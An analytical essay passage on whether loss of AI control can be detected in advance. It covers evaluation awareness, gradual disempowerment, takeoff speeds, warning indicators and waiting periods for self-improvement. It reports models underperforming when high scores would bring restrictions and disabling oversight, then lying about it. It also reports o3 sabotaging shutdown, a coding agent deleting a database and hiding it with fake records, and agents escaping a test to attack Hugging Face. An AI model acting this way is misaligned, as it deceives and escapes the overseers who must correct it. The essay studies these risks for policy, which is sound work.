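How much this weakens a test depends on how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that before testing, developers think a model has an 80% chance of being safe, a 15% chance of being unsafe in ways the tests will reveal, and a 5% chance of being unsafe but well behaved whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, passing them all rules out only the second possibility. The chance that the model is safe rises to about 94% and stays there, however many more tests it passes. The chance of the third possibility rises slightly, to about 6%.

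If the concealing kind of model failed to recognise one test in ten, and misbehaved on each test it missed, a clean record on 20 independent tests would reduce that 6% to under 1%. If it failed to recognise only one in a hundred, the same record would reduce it only to about 5%. Real tests also resemble one another, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise the next, and 20 of them may provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites a study in which the best model was still worse than people at telling tests from real use, which suggests that tests still provided some evidence. But models appear to get better at telling the difference as they get larger, so we should expect tests to provide less.

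This matters for lines because, as *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) notes, thresholds for AI risk often rest on measurable indicators such as model evaluations. Suppose two rivals agree to stop when a model scores above some level on a dangerous task. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. The agreement would attach that kind of consequence to a high score. The same doubt applies to a promise to continue only while people can monitor what models do, if tests are the evidence that they can. A failed test is still a good reason to investigate, but a pass is less informative, especially to the rival, who can't see how the other side ran the test.

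### Dependence that costs too much to reverse

People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials to carry out policy, and soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes companies and states to use it, and they have less and less reason to look after the people it replaces.

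States that rely on oil revenue already show a mild version of this. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less need to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect, and they think attempts to fix one system may weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the money on influencing policy and public opinion.

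The usual statistics might look excellent throughout. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In their scenario, GDP grows, crime falls, public services improve, and elections take place on schedule. Politicians still make the decisions, but they increasingly rely on AI advice about which laws to pass and how to write them.

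Shutdown trials wouldn't reveal the problem either, because every AI system in this scenario might switch off on command. But people couldn't switch them all off and still run hospitals and pay wages. This is passive loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues leave out of their chapter on loss of control and Stix and colleagues exclude from their degrees of loss of control.

People can delegate heavily to AI without yet losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They would count disempowerment as permanent only if there were no realistic way to restore people's influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses the term "reversibility threshold" for the point beyond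 which institutions can't rebuild lost human capacity by normal means. The threshold moves because it depends on how fast AI improves and how deeply institutions have delegated. To date the crossing, an observer would have to estimate what reversal would require and how much people would be willing to sacrifice for it, and both would keep changing.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) contains a mathematical model in which human skill drops abruptly once AI passes a critical level of capability. In the model, a society that delegates a skill for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover it. That seems far too long for skills that people could relearn from books and recordings. Still, recovery is plausibly slower than decline, because a hospital can close its training programme in a day but needs years to produce experienced staff.

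In the model, people are most vulnerable when AI is perfectly reliable, because they never have to manage without it. The suggested remedy is to hold "fire drills" in which people do the work themselves, which is fairly close to testing the brakes. Unlike an AI that recognises a test, an out-of-practice surgeon can't fake competence during a drill. But when one hospital works without AI for a day, its suppliers, its bank and the electricity grid carry on as usual, so a successful drill is weak evidence that a whole country could do the same.

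### Choices that close before the disaster

In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the "point of no return", the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before AI systems run anything, and before conspicuous milestones such as the world economy doubling in four years.

He gives three examples. In the first, a company has safely contained a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to make such systems share human aims, and competitors who can't be persuaded of the danger will soon build their own. In the second, fairly weak AI has spread through the economy and makes so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects can no longer take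 the risk seriously.

In the example of the locked-up AI, the company could shut its system down at any time, so the company hasn't lost control of anything by the EU code's definition. But people have lost the chance to change where events are heading, and no trial run on an AI system will show this. They might discover it by proposing a treaty and failing to get one, but that would be weak evidence, because treaties that fail one year sometimes succeed a few years later.

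A point of no return also depends on who is acting and what they can do. A tanker heading for rocks reaches it sooner with only a rudder than with tugs standing by. Kokotajlo defines his version relative to the people now working to reduce AI risk, and a government with the power to close data centres might reach its own much later. He also allows that influence may decline over several years, and that the decline may have begun years ago. Historians could know everything that happened and still disagree about the date, since they would have to judge what people could have achieved by acting differently. Of the ways to lose control considered here, this is the least suited to a single line, because rivals with different options would reach it at different times.

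### When smaller failures would come first

Many people expect control to fail in small, recoverable ways before it fails completely, and there is evidence for this. Bengio and colleagues report that models in laboratory experiments have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In February 2026 they judged that such models "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". The July break-out that ended in the attack on Hugging Face was more serious but still recoverable. Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may serve as early warnings, and other researchers have proposed indicators to watch for.

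For the treacherous turn, the arithmetic above partly supports this expectation. If success is worth ten times as much to a system as cooperation, an attempt becomes worthwhile once it has a 10% chance of working. Nine out of ten such attempts would fail, and people would probably notice some of them. Systems that misjudge their chances or expect their developers to replace them soon would also try too early. With many companies training many models, it would be surprising if every model waited. A warning is least likely from a system that is patient and judges its chances well, because cooperating now lets it wait for better odds. A warning is also unlikely in the happy sponsor case, where the system has no reason to misbehave until it discovers the new option.

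Bostrom replied to this expectation in advance. He expected accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic, but thought people would fix them by making the AI smarter. They would learn that smarter AI is safer, which is true until the treacherous turn. His reply works for accidents caused by incompetence, but less well for the laboratory cases in which models disabled oversight or made false statements, because few people would see those as a reason to make the models smarter. Developers have seen such behaviour well before any AI could take over, so in this respect the warnings have been better than Bostrom predicted. Developers could still train away the visible cases and take their absence as proof of success.

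When dependence on AI grows gradually, small failures are very likely to come first, because different organisations will become dependent at different times. A firm that can't operate during an AI outage learns that it depends on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, so researchers could check whether the teams' work still reflects what their human members value. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control in armed forces might go unnoticed until people had already ceded authority, but suggests that long-term studies could reveal the trend earlier. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. A slump or a long outage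 would give people a chance to see how much they could still do for themselves.

Whether such failures help depends on how organisations respond. After an outage, a hospital could retrain its staff or buy a second AI system as a backup. The backup is probably cheaper, and it would make another outage less likely, but it would also make the hospital more dependent on AI. Failures are therefore most likely to provide useful warnings while AI is still unreliable enough to fail now and then and the organisations that use it can afford to keep an alternative.

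Small failures may also come before a point of no return, but in two of Kokotajlo's examples the main problem is that people who see the danger can't get enough others to act on it. To help, a failure would have to happen while a slowdown was still politically possible, and be shocking enough to change minds in more than one company or country. If only one of two rivals took it seriously and paused, the other might use the pause to catch up.

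## The case that warning signs come first

Small failures of control are only one kind of warning. People who reject the fourth step of the argument usually claim more broadly that weaker versions of a dangerous technology arrive before the dangerous one, and that everyone will notice their effects. They can accept that nobody will identify the exact moment of a break, as long as people have seen enough by then to act.

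### Very powerful before incredibly powerful

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known version of this view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI that far surpasses them. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, by which he meant that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows by around 3% a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which people would notice.

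His reasoning is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. People would use it, so growth might reach 50% a year before it reached 100%. He guessed that getting from one to the other would take years, rather than months or decades. That would give governments time to respond and let researchers try out safety methods on AI similar to the dangerous kind. He didn't find this especially comforting, because people could easily waste a few years of very rapid change.

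The argument depends on developers trying hard to make AI useful. Christiano uses the same point to answer the comparison between chimpanzee and human brains. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build power stations, so that ability could increase suddenly as a side effect of some small change. AI companies work on usefulness directly, so it should improve more steadily.

That answer is less reassuring about loss of control. Christiano himself notes that features of a technology nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. AI companies compete to make their models better at programming, but they aren't trying to make them better at hiding things from their developers. His argument therefore gives good reason to expect usefulness to rise steadily, but much less reason to expect the same of the abilities people fear most.

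When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky guaranteed that, whatever happened, people could look back afterwards and find earlier systems that had foreshadowed the final one. But he denied that a system with 95% of the final system's technology must have even 10% of its effect. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, added little to earlier AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also could not think of an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He expected the world economy to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly.

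Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Amazon won a market in which the winner gets most of the money, so it isn't surprising that the runners-up are worth little. Christiano's claim is about the whole field of AI, and online shopping as a whole did grow fairly steadily. Still, neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky was certain. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

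### What would show up in the economy

Even if Christiano is right about the technology, economic statistics may give little warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until it was about to transform it. Suppose AI produces a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth is 3.3% in the first year, 4.1% in the second and 7.4% in the third, then 19%, 58% and 142% in the next three. Statisticians would have seen little out of the ordinary for the first two years. The first one-year doubling begins midway through the fifth year, before any four-year doubling has finished, so this steady process counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

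In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy, which would delay the economic signs further. Assuming that human-level AI arrives this century, he gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than three years to go from handling 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to handling all of them. For AI research alone, he puts that chance at 30%. People who watch the research would therefore probably get longer notice than people who watch GDP, but neither group could count on much time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

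In 2018 Christiano proposed a four-year doubling of world output as an economic warning sign. By November 2026 output had come nowhere near doubling in four years, yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reported that Christiano had gone on a podcast to warn that extremely capable AI might arrive within a year. Well-informed people can evidently become alarmed without the economic sign, but if extremely capable AI did arrive within a year, that sign would have come too late to help.

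### Normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt there is a single crossing to detect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to adopt those products. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because each step has its own speed limit.

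Their follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), contrasts artificial general intelligence with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, an exploding bomb, and the effects on the war were immediate. AGI would have neither property. A system's effects depend on the products people build with it and the authority they give it, which are still unsettled on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect. This resembles the fourth step of the argument, except that they think nothing abrupt happens at that point, so recognising it late does little harm.

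They also separate capability, which is how well a system solves tasks, from power, which is what it can do to its surroundings. People decide how much power to give an AI system and could keep it under supervision however capable it becomes, so no level of capability makes loss of control inevitable. If that is right, observers should watch the permissions systems are given, which organisations can record, rather than test scores. But the agent that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of its test environment, so a capable enough system can sometimes take power that nobody gave it.

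They also doubt the fifth step, in which one side pulls far ahead. They argue that nobody can keep secrets when hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. That gap matters little if AI takes decades to spread, but a great deal if software is doubling in efficiency every few weeks.

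The record of AI adoption so far partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In September 2026 Narayanan pointed to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code in many companies. Engineers still have jobs, and teams release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in most office work, because people will keep the parts of the job that are too hard to specify as tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that there are strict speed limits. But even if both claims are right, a self-improvement loop inside an AI company wouldn't depend on hospitals and banks changing how they work.

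Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. *AGI is not a milestone* allows that self-improvement might cause some discontinuities even if AI spreads slowly, and it calls for early warning systems. In 2026 Narayanan went further, writing that people could lose control of AI if its development became a closed loop with no human involvement, and that this loop is a better target for regulation than the amount of compute. Such a rule would resemble the nuclear firebreak, because having no people involved differs in kind from having a few. However, a company could keep one employee who approves everything without reading it, so rivals would still have to agree on how much involvement counts.

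He also thinks that while productivity gains are obvious, real scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. So a leading sceptic of sudden change agrees that people would be slow to recognise faster research. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that readers shouldn't have moved towards its view just because one model, GPT-5, disappointed them. That is sensible, but an impressive model would presumably be weak evidence too, and it is hard to tell what would change anyone's mind quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society to cope with many kinds of harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that attempts to keep AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, and a line between rivals has a similar weakness.

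### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Language models offer a small-scale test of whether abilities arrive with warning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples was arithmetic, where models failed almost completely up to a certain size and then improved sharply. If abilities really appear like this, a company might train a slightly larger model and find it can do something dangerous that the last one couldn't do at all.

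Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. The arithmetic tests gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved steadily with size. More than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two ways of scoring. The researchers also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher score.

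Suppose a model has to get 20 steps right in a row to complete a task, and its chance of success is the same at each step. If that chance is 0.80, the model completes the task about 1% of the time, because 0.80²⁰ is about 0.01. At 0.85 it completes the task 4% of the time, at 0.90 it does so 12% of the time, and at 0.95, 36%. Accuracy at each step has risen evenly, but someone who records only completed tasks sees almost no success at first and then a rapid rise.

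This mostly helps people who want a warning, because they can measure the steps separately or run the task more often. In this example, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 has a 79% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row, so testers would probably conclude that it couldn't do the task. Over 300 attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who run enough attempts could therefore find a dangerous ability long before it became reliable.

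But all-or-nothing scores are sometimes the right ones. A burglar who gets through nineteen of twenty locks hasn't stolen anything. If harm requires every step to succeed, it arrives suddenly, and the smooth measure is useful only to someone already tracking the right steps. Schaeffer and colleagues started from jumps that other people had found and then looked for a score that removed them, whereas a tester who wants a warning has to choose the score before the jump happens.

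Scores on multiple-choice tests are difficult to predict as models grow. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (ICML 2025), Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve such tests. Researchers can predict fairly well how likely a bigger model is to produce a given piece of text. But a multiple-choice score depends on how the probability of the right answer compares with those of a few wrong ones. Suppose a bigger model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, up from 20% in a smaller model, but gives the most likely wrong answer 35%, up from 15%. The bigger model will then get wrong a question that the smaller one got right. To predict the score, researchers would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change on each question.

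Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* to see how often performance on a task followed a simple trend that would let someone predict a larger model's results from smaller ones. It did so in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. The other 61% were not all sudden jumps, since some results were just noisy or went down. Someone who relies on a single test for an early warning may therefore not get one.

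### Capability has no agreed unit

Whether AI progress is smooth also depends on the scale used to measure it. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, so we can say that a room is heating up faster than before. AI capability has no unit like that. If one student gets six questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but not 50% better, and nobody knows whether the improvement from four to six is as big as the improvement from six to eight.

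METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish 293-minute tasks half the time. For the next version, Opus 4.6, it estimated 719 minutes. How big an advance these measurements show depends on the unit of capability. If minutes were the true unit, the update would be a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. If the true unit is a doubling of task length, the update was worth about 1.3 units, which is good but not extraordinary.

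Indexes that combine many tests have this problem too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, assumes that scores on every test rise along the same S-shaped curve as models improve. A different assumption could keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them. Adding harder tests can also make steady progress look like acceleration, if those tests separate the latest models more sharply than the old tests did.

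Neither people who expect a discontinuity nor people who expect steady progress can prove their case from a capability graph, because stretching the vertical axis can make a jump look like a smooth rise, or the reverse. The second step of the argument, which relies on measures rising without a natural break, therefore depends partly on how people chose to scale those measures. The problem is less serious for specific outcomes, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer network or how many times one has done so, because these don't depend on the scale.

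### When a smooth approach gives a warning

It is possible to recognise smooth progress towards a sudden change. Yudkowsky's own example of a precursor was the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical. The physicists who built it under Enrico Fermi counted neutrons as they added each layer of uranium and graphite, and from the counts they could predict which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. They could foresee this abrupt change because they had a theory that connected the neutron counts to the critical point.

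Without the theory, the same rising neutron counts would have had no particular meaning. For a smooth process to give useful warning, observers also need to know which quantity matters and roughly what value is dangerous, and the process has to be slow enough for them to act on that knowledge. Self-improvement comes closest to meeting these conditions, because economists have a candidate quantity, the returns to research, although their estimates are too rough to establish its value. There is no comparable quantity for loss of control. If an AI system will try to escape once it expects to succeed, its developers would need to know what it wants and how it rates its chances.

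Yudkowsky thinks developers may also misread a visible precursor. If they notice an early model avoiding behaviour they dislike, they will probably congratulate themselves on how well it has learned.

People have often had to watch for danger without a theory that predicts it. During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts couldn't calculate the date of a missile attack, so they listed what an enemy would probably do beforehand, such as moving forces and building up equipment, and watched for those actions. This method is called indications and warning. An indicator is an action on the list, and an indication is evidence that the action is happening.

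### An alert for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the method to AI. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, in which a system pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of people or of other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction
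- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that only looked right in training
- drift, in which good behaviour gradually decays with use; recursive self-improvement appears here as a future concern

A video game provides a clear example of goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, and the agent seemed to be learning to collect coins. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end.

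The report combines indications into six warning levels:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
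| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. On its own, this result would be a Level 1 indication. A rising level, rather than any single alarm, is supposed to trigger responses that companies and governments have agreed on in advance.

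It is hard to say which level applies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to do so for now, but they discuss the coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025. The agent then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion, and falsely said that the data couldn't be restored. They count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case therefore involved three indicators at once, along with concealment and measurable harm, all of which are on the list for Level 4. But it was also isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. The report doesn't make clear whether Level 4 requires everything on its list. Two governments that both accepted the scheme could therefore disagree over whether the same incident was Level 2 or Level 4, and each would have a reason to prefer the level that suited its interests.

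The attack on Hugging Face is just as hard to assign to a level. It began in an internal evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but the victim was a real company.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere. Their presence therefore no longer distinguishes one year from another, and the level has to depend on how common and how serious the incidents are. Raw counts would mislead, because incidents can increase just from more people using AI. Observers would need a rate, such as incidents per million tasks, and only AI companies have the figures to calculate it.

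Cold War analysts had an advantage over people watching for signs of AI scheming, because an army can't invade without moving and large movements are hard to hide from satellites. An AI system that schemes successfully may leave no sign, so the incidents on record come disproportionately from systems that schemed badly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They expect unforeseen routes to loss of control, and they say that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale. At the highest levels, AI may act too fast for people to contain it. Organisations could also lose meaningful control before they recognise the warning signs.

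Even so, the method could shorten the detection lag. People who have agreed beforehand on what to look for are less likely to explain away each incident, as the students in the smoke-filled room did. A shared list of signs might also help rivals, since both could see public incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. But a warning is only evidence that danger is probably closer. To use warnings for restraint, they have to decide at what level to stop and how many incidents count as "widespread". Nothing about AI changes between the 49th incident and the 50th, so a stopping rule based on warning signs would be an arbitrary line too.

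## The case for speed limits or an immediate stop instead of a capability line

If nobody knows how capable AI must be before it becomes dangerous, it may be a mistake to look for a capability level at which to stop. Rivals could instead agree to limit how fast they advance, to stop immediately, or to stay far enough from dangerous capabilities that they would have time to catch anyone who cheats. Each of these ideas had serious supporters by the end of 2026.

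### Amodei's case for slowing down

The best-known advocate of a speed limit is Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies it would apply to. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with equally bad aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

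He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so they are worth studying. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and they used it well, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would be useful even if nobody knew where the danger lies.

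In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal use.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
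4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with no human intervention or understanding.
5. The government blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The fifth principle is a capability line that a company can cross if it improves its safeguards, so Amodei also wants a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could make the wait much longer. He offers this as "a principled way to draw a line" between full self-improvement and mundane uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data.

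Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment, and safety and security researchers can use the new model during the wait. It also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead.

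### How a waiting period slows the loop

Suppose model A helps to build model B, which is better at research and then helps to build model C. The waiting period runs from B's completion to the day B starts work on C. If all research stopped during that period, each generation would take longer by the full length of the wait.

But people can carry on developing C with A's help. If B does research g times as fast as A, then during a wait of w days they get through as much work as B would have done in w/g days. The delay is therefore

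w · (1 − 1/g)

If B is twice as fast as A, the company loses half the wait, but if B is only 25% faster, it loses a fifth, or about three days out of 14. The formula holds as long as the company can't finish C before the wait is over.

The table shows how many days a generation would take with different waits, assuming that each model does research twice as fast as the last and that each new model takes twice as much research to build. Without a wait, all generations would therefore be equally long.

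| Wait | Six-month generation, research stops | Six-month generation, research continues | One-month generation, research stops | One-month generation, research continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 182 | 30 | 30 |
| 14 days | 196 | 189 | 44 | 37 |
| 60 days | 242 | 212 | 90 | 60 |
| 90 days | 272 | 227 | 120 | 70 |

In the bottom right-hand corner, generations follow each other so quickly that even the previous model is still on hold for the first 20 days, and the company has to use the one before that.

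A 14-day wait lengthens a six-month generation by 4 to 8%, but a one-month generation by 23 to 47%. The wait therefore has more effect as progress speeds up, even if nobody notices that a self-improvement loop has begun. This is an advantage if people recognise the discontinuity only afterwards. Ord found that growth could become infinite only if the generation time shrank to zero, and a fixed wait prevents that.

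Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose that each generation doubles the efficiency of AI software and that building it takes almost no time apart from the wait. Even if research stopped during every wait, a 90-day rule would allow four doublings a year, which is a sixteenfold improvement. A 60-day rule would allow six, or a 64-fold improvement. A 14-day rule would allow 26, so it would barely limit growth.

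More detailed forecasts also find modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and he generously assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

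Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. Their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. But as in the formula, the delays are short because companies carry on with an AI model that is only slightly worse.

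A different kind of speed limit restricts how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping this at 15% of a company's compute, with an auditor to check it. The company in their example starts at 64%. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they still think is too little to prevent an AI takeover. The cap would take effect immediately, whereas a waiting period does nothing until there is a new model to hold back. For this reason, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally have both.

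### Days are easy to count once the clock starts

Speed limits are arbitrary too, since nothing special happens on the 60th day of a wait or when a company's research share reaches 15%. But choosing the wrong number probably does less harm than it would with a capability line. If lawmakers choose a 60-day wait when 90 days was right, AI develops somewhat faster than it should. A capability line set just beyond the danger point fails completely, because AI reaches the danger point before the line.

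Rivals can also agree on how to count days if they agree on when to start. During training, a company saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the count could start at the first, the last or one in between. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that the company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact checkpoint. The company could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. This makes the start of the wait hard to dispute.

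It is harder to say which models have to wait. Annawang's rule covers a family of models once one of them is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete a wait, and Amodei's covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". Both rules need a threshold on some measure of capability. A company could try to stay below that threshold by making many small improvements, unless the rule counted them together. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also uses a threshold, since it defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level arrives. So a speed limit can reduce how much depends on a capability threshold, but these versions still need one.

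Companies also need to know that their competitors are waiting, because a company that leaves its best model idle looks the same from outside as one that is using it. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, it said that the leading companies would need a credible way to show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide one.

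Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests requiring companies to make a model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He argues that safeguards too weak for public use are also too weak for self-improvement, just as a pit bull too dangerous for the park is too dangerous to leave at home with a baby. Outsiders would know the release date, but only someone inside the company could tell whether it had started using the model early. The rule would also give the public access to very capable models, and Patel acknowledges that some people think the best ones are already too dangerous to release.

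### Stopping the car

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a speed limit is no answer to an unknown danger point. Like Scher, he compares AI development to driving near a cliff edge in fog. In his response to Amodei's first essay, the cliff is the Grand Canyon and the car is going at 90 km/h. He wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, when the driver needs to stop. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

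Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days if research stopped completely during each wait, or by 42 days if it continued at half speed, as in the table. He says he would normally be delighted with three extra months of life, but that Amodei has better options, including giving up the project.

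Whether slowing down helps the driver depends on how far he can see. On a dry road, a car at 90 km/h needs about 70 metres to stop, including a second for the driver to react. At 85 it needs about 63 metres, and at 50 about 28. If the driver can see 40 metres ahead, slowing to 50 will save him, but slowing to 85 won't. If he can hardly see his hand in front of him, as in Häggström's version, he has to stop.

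With AI, the distance the driver can see is the amount of warning before a break, and the stopping distance is how far development would continue after people noticed the warning. Häggström's conclusion is therefore strongest for a deceptive system that gives no sign until it can win. It is weaker for a self-improvement loop that becomes obvious after a few doublings, though even then a 14-day wait might not slow development enough.

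Slowing down doesn't make a canyon less dangerous, so the comparison leaves out Amodei's main reason for wanting time, which is to make AI safer along the way. But researchers could also study today's models after a stop, so this reason supports taking more time and doesn't show that development should continue. His other reasons for rejecting a stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", are that he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

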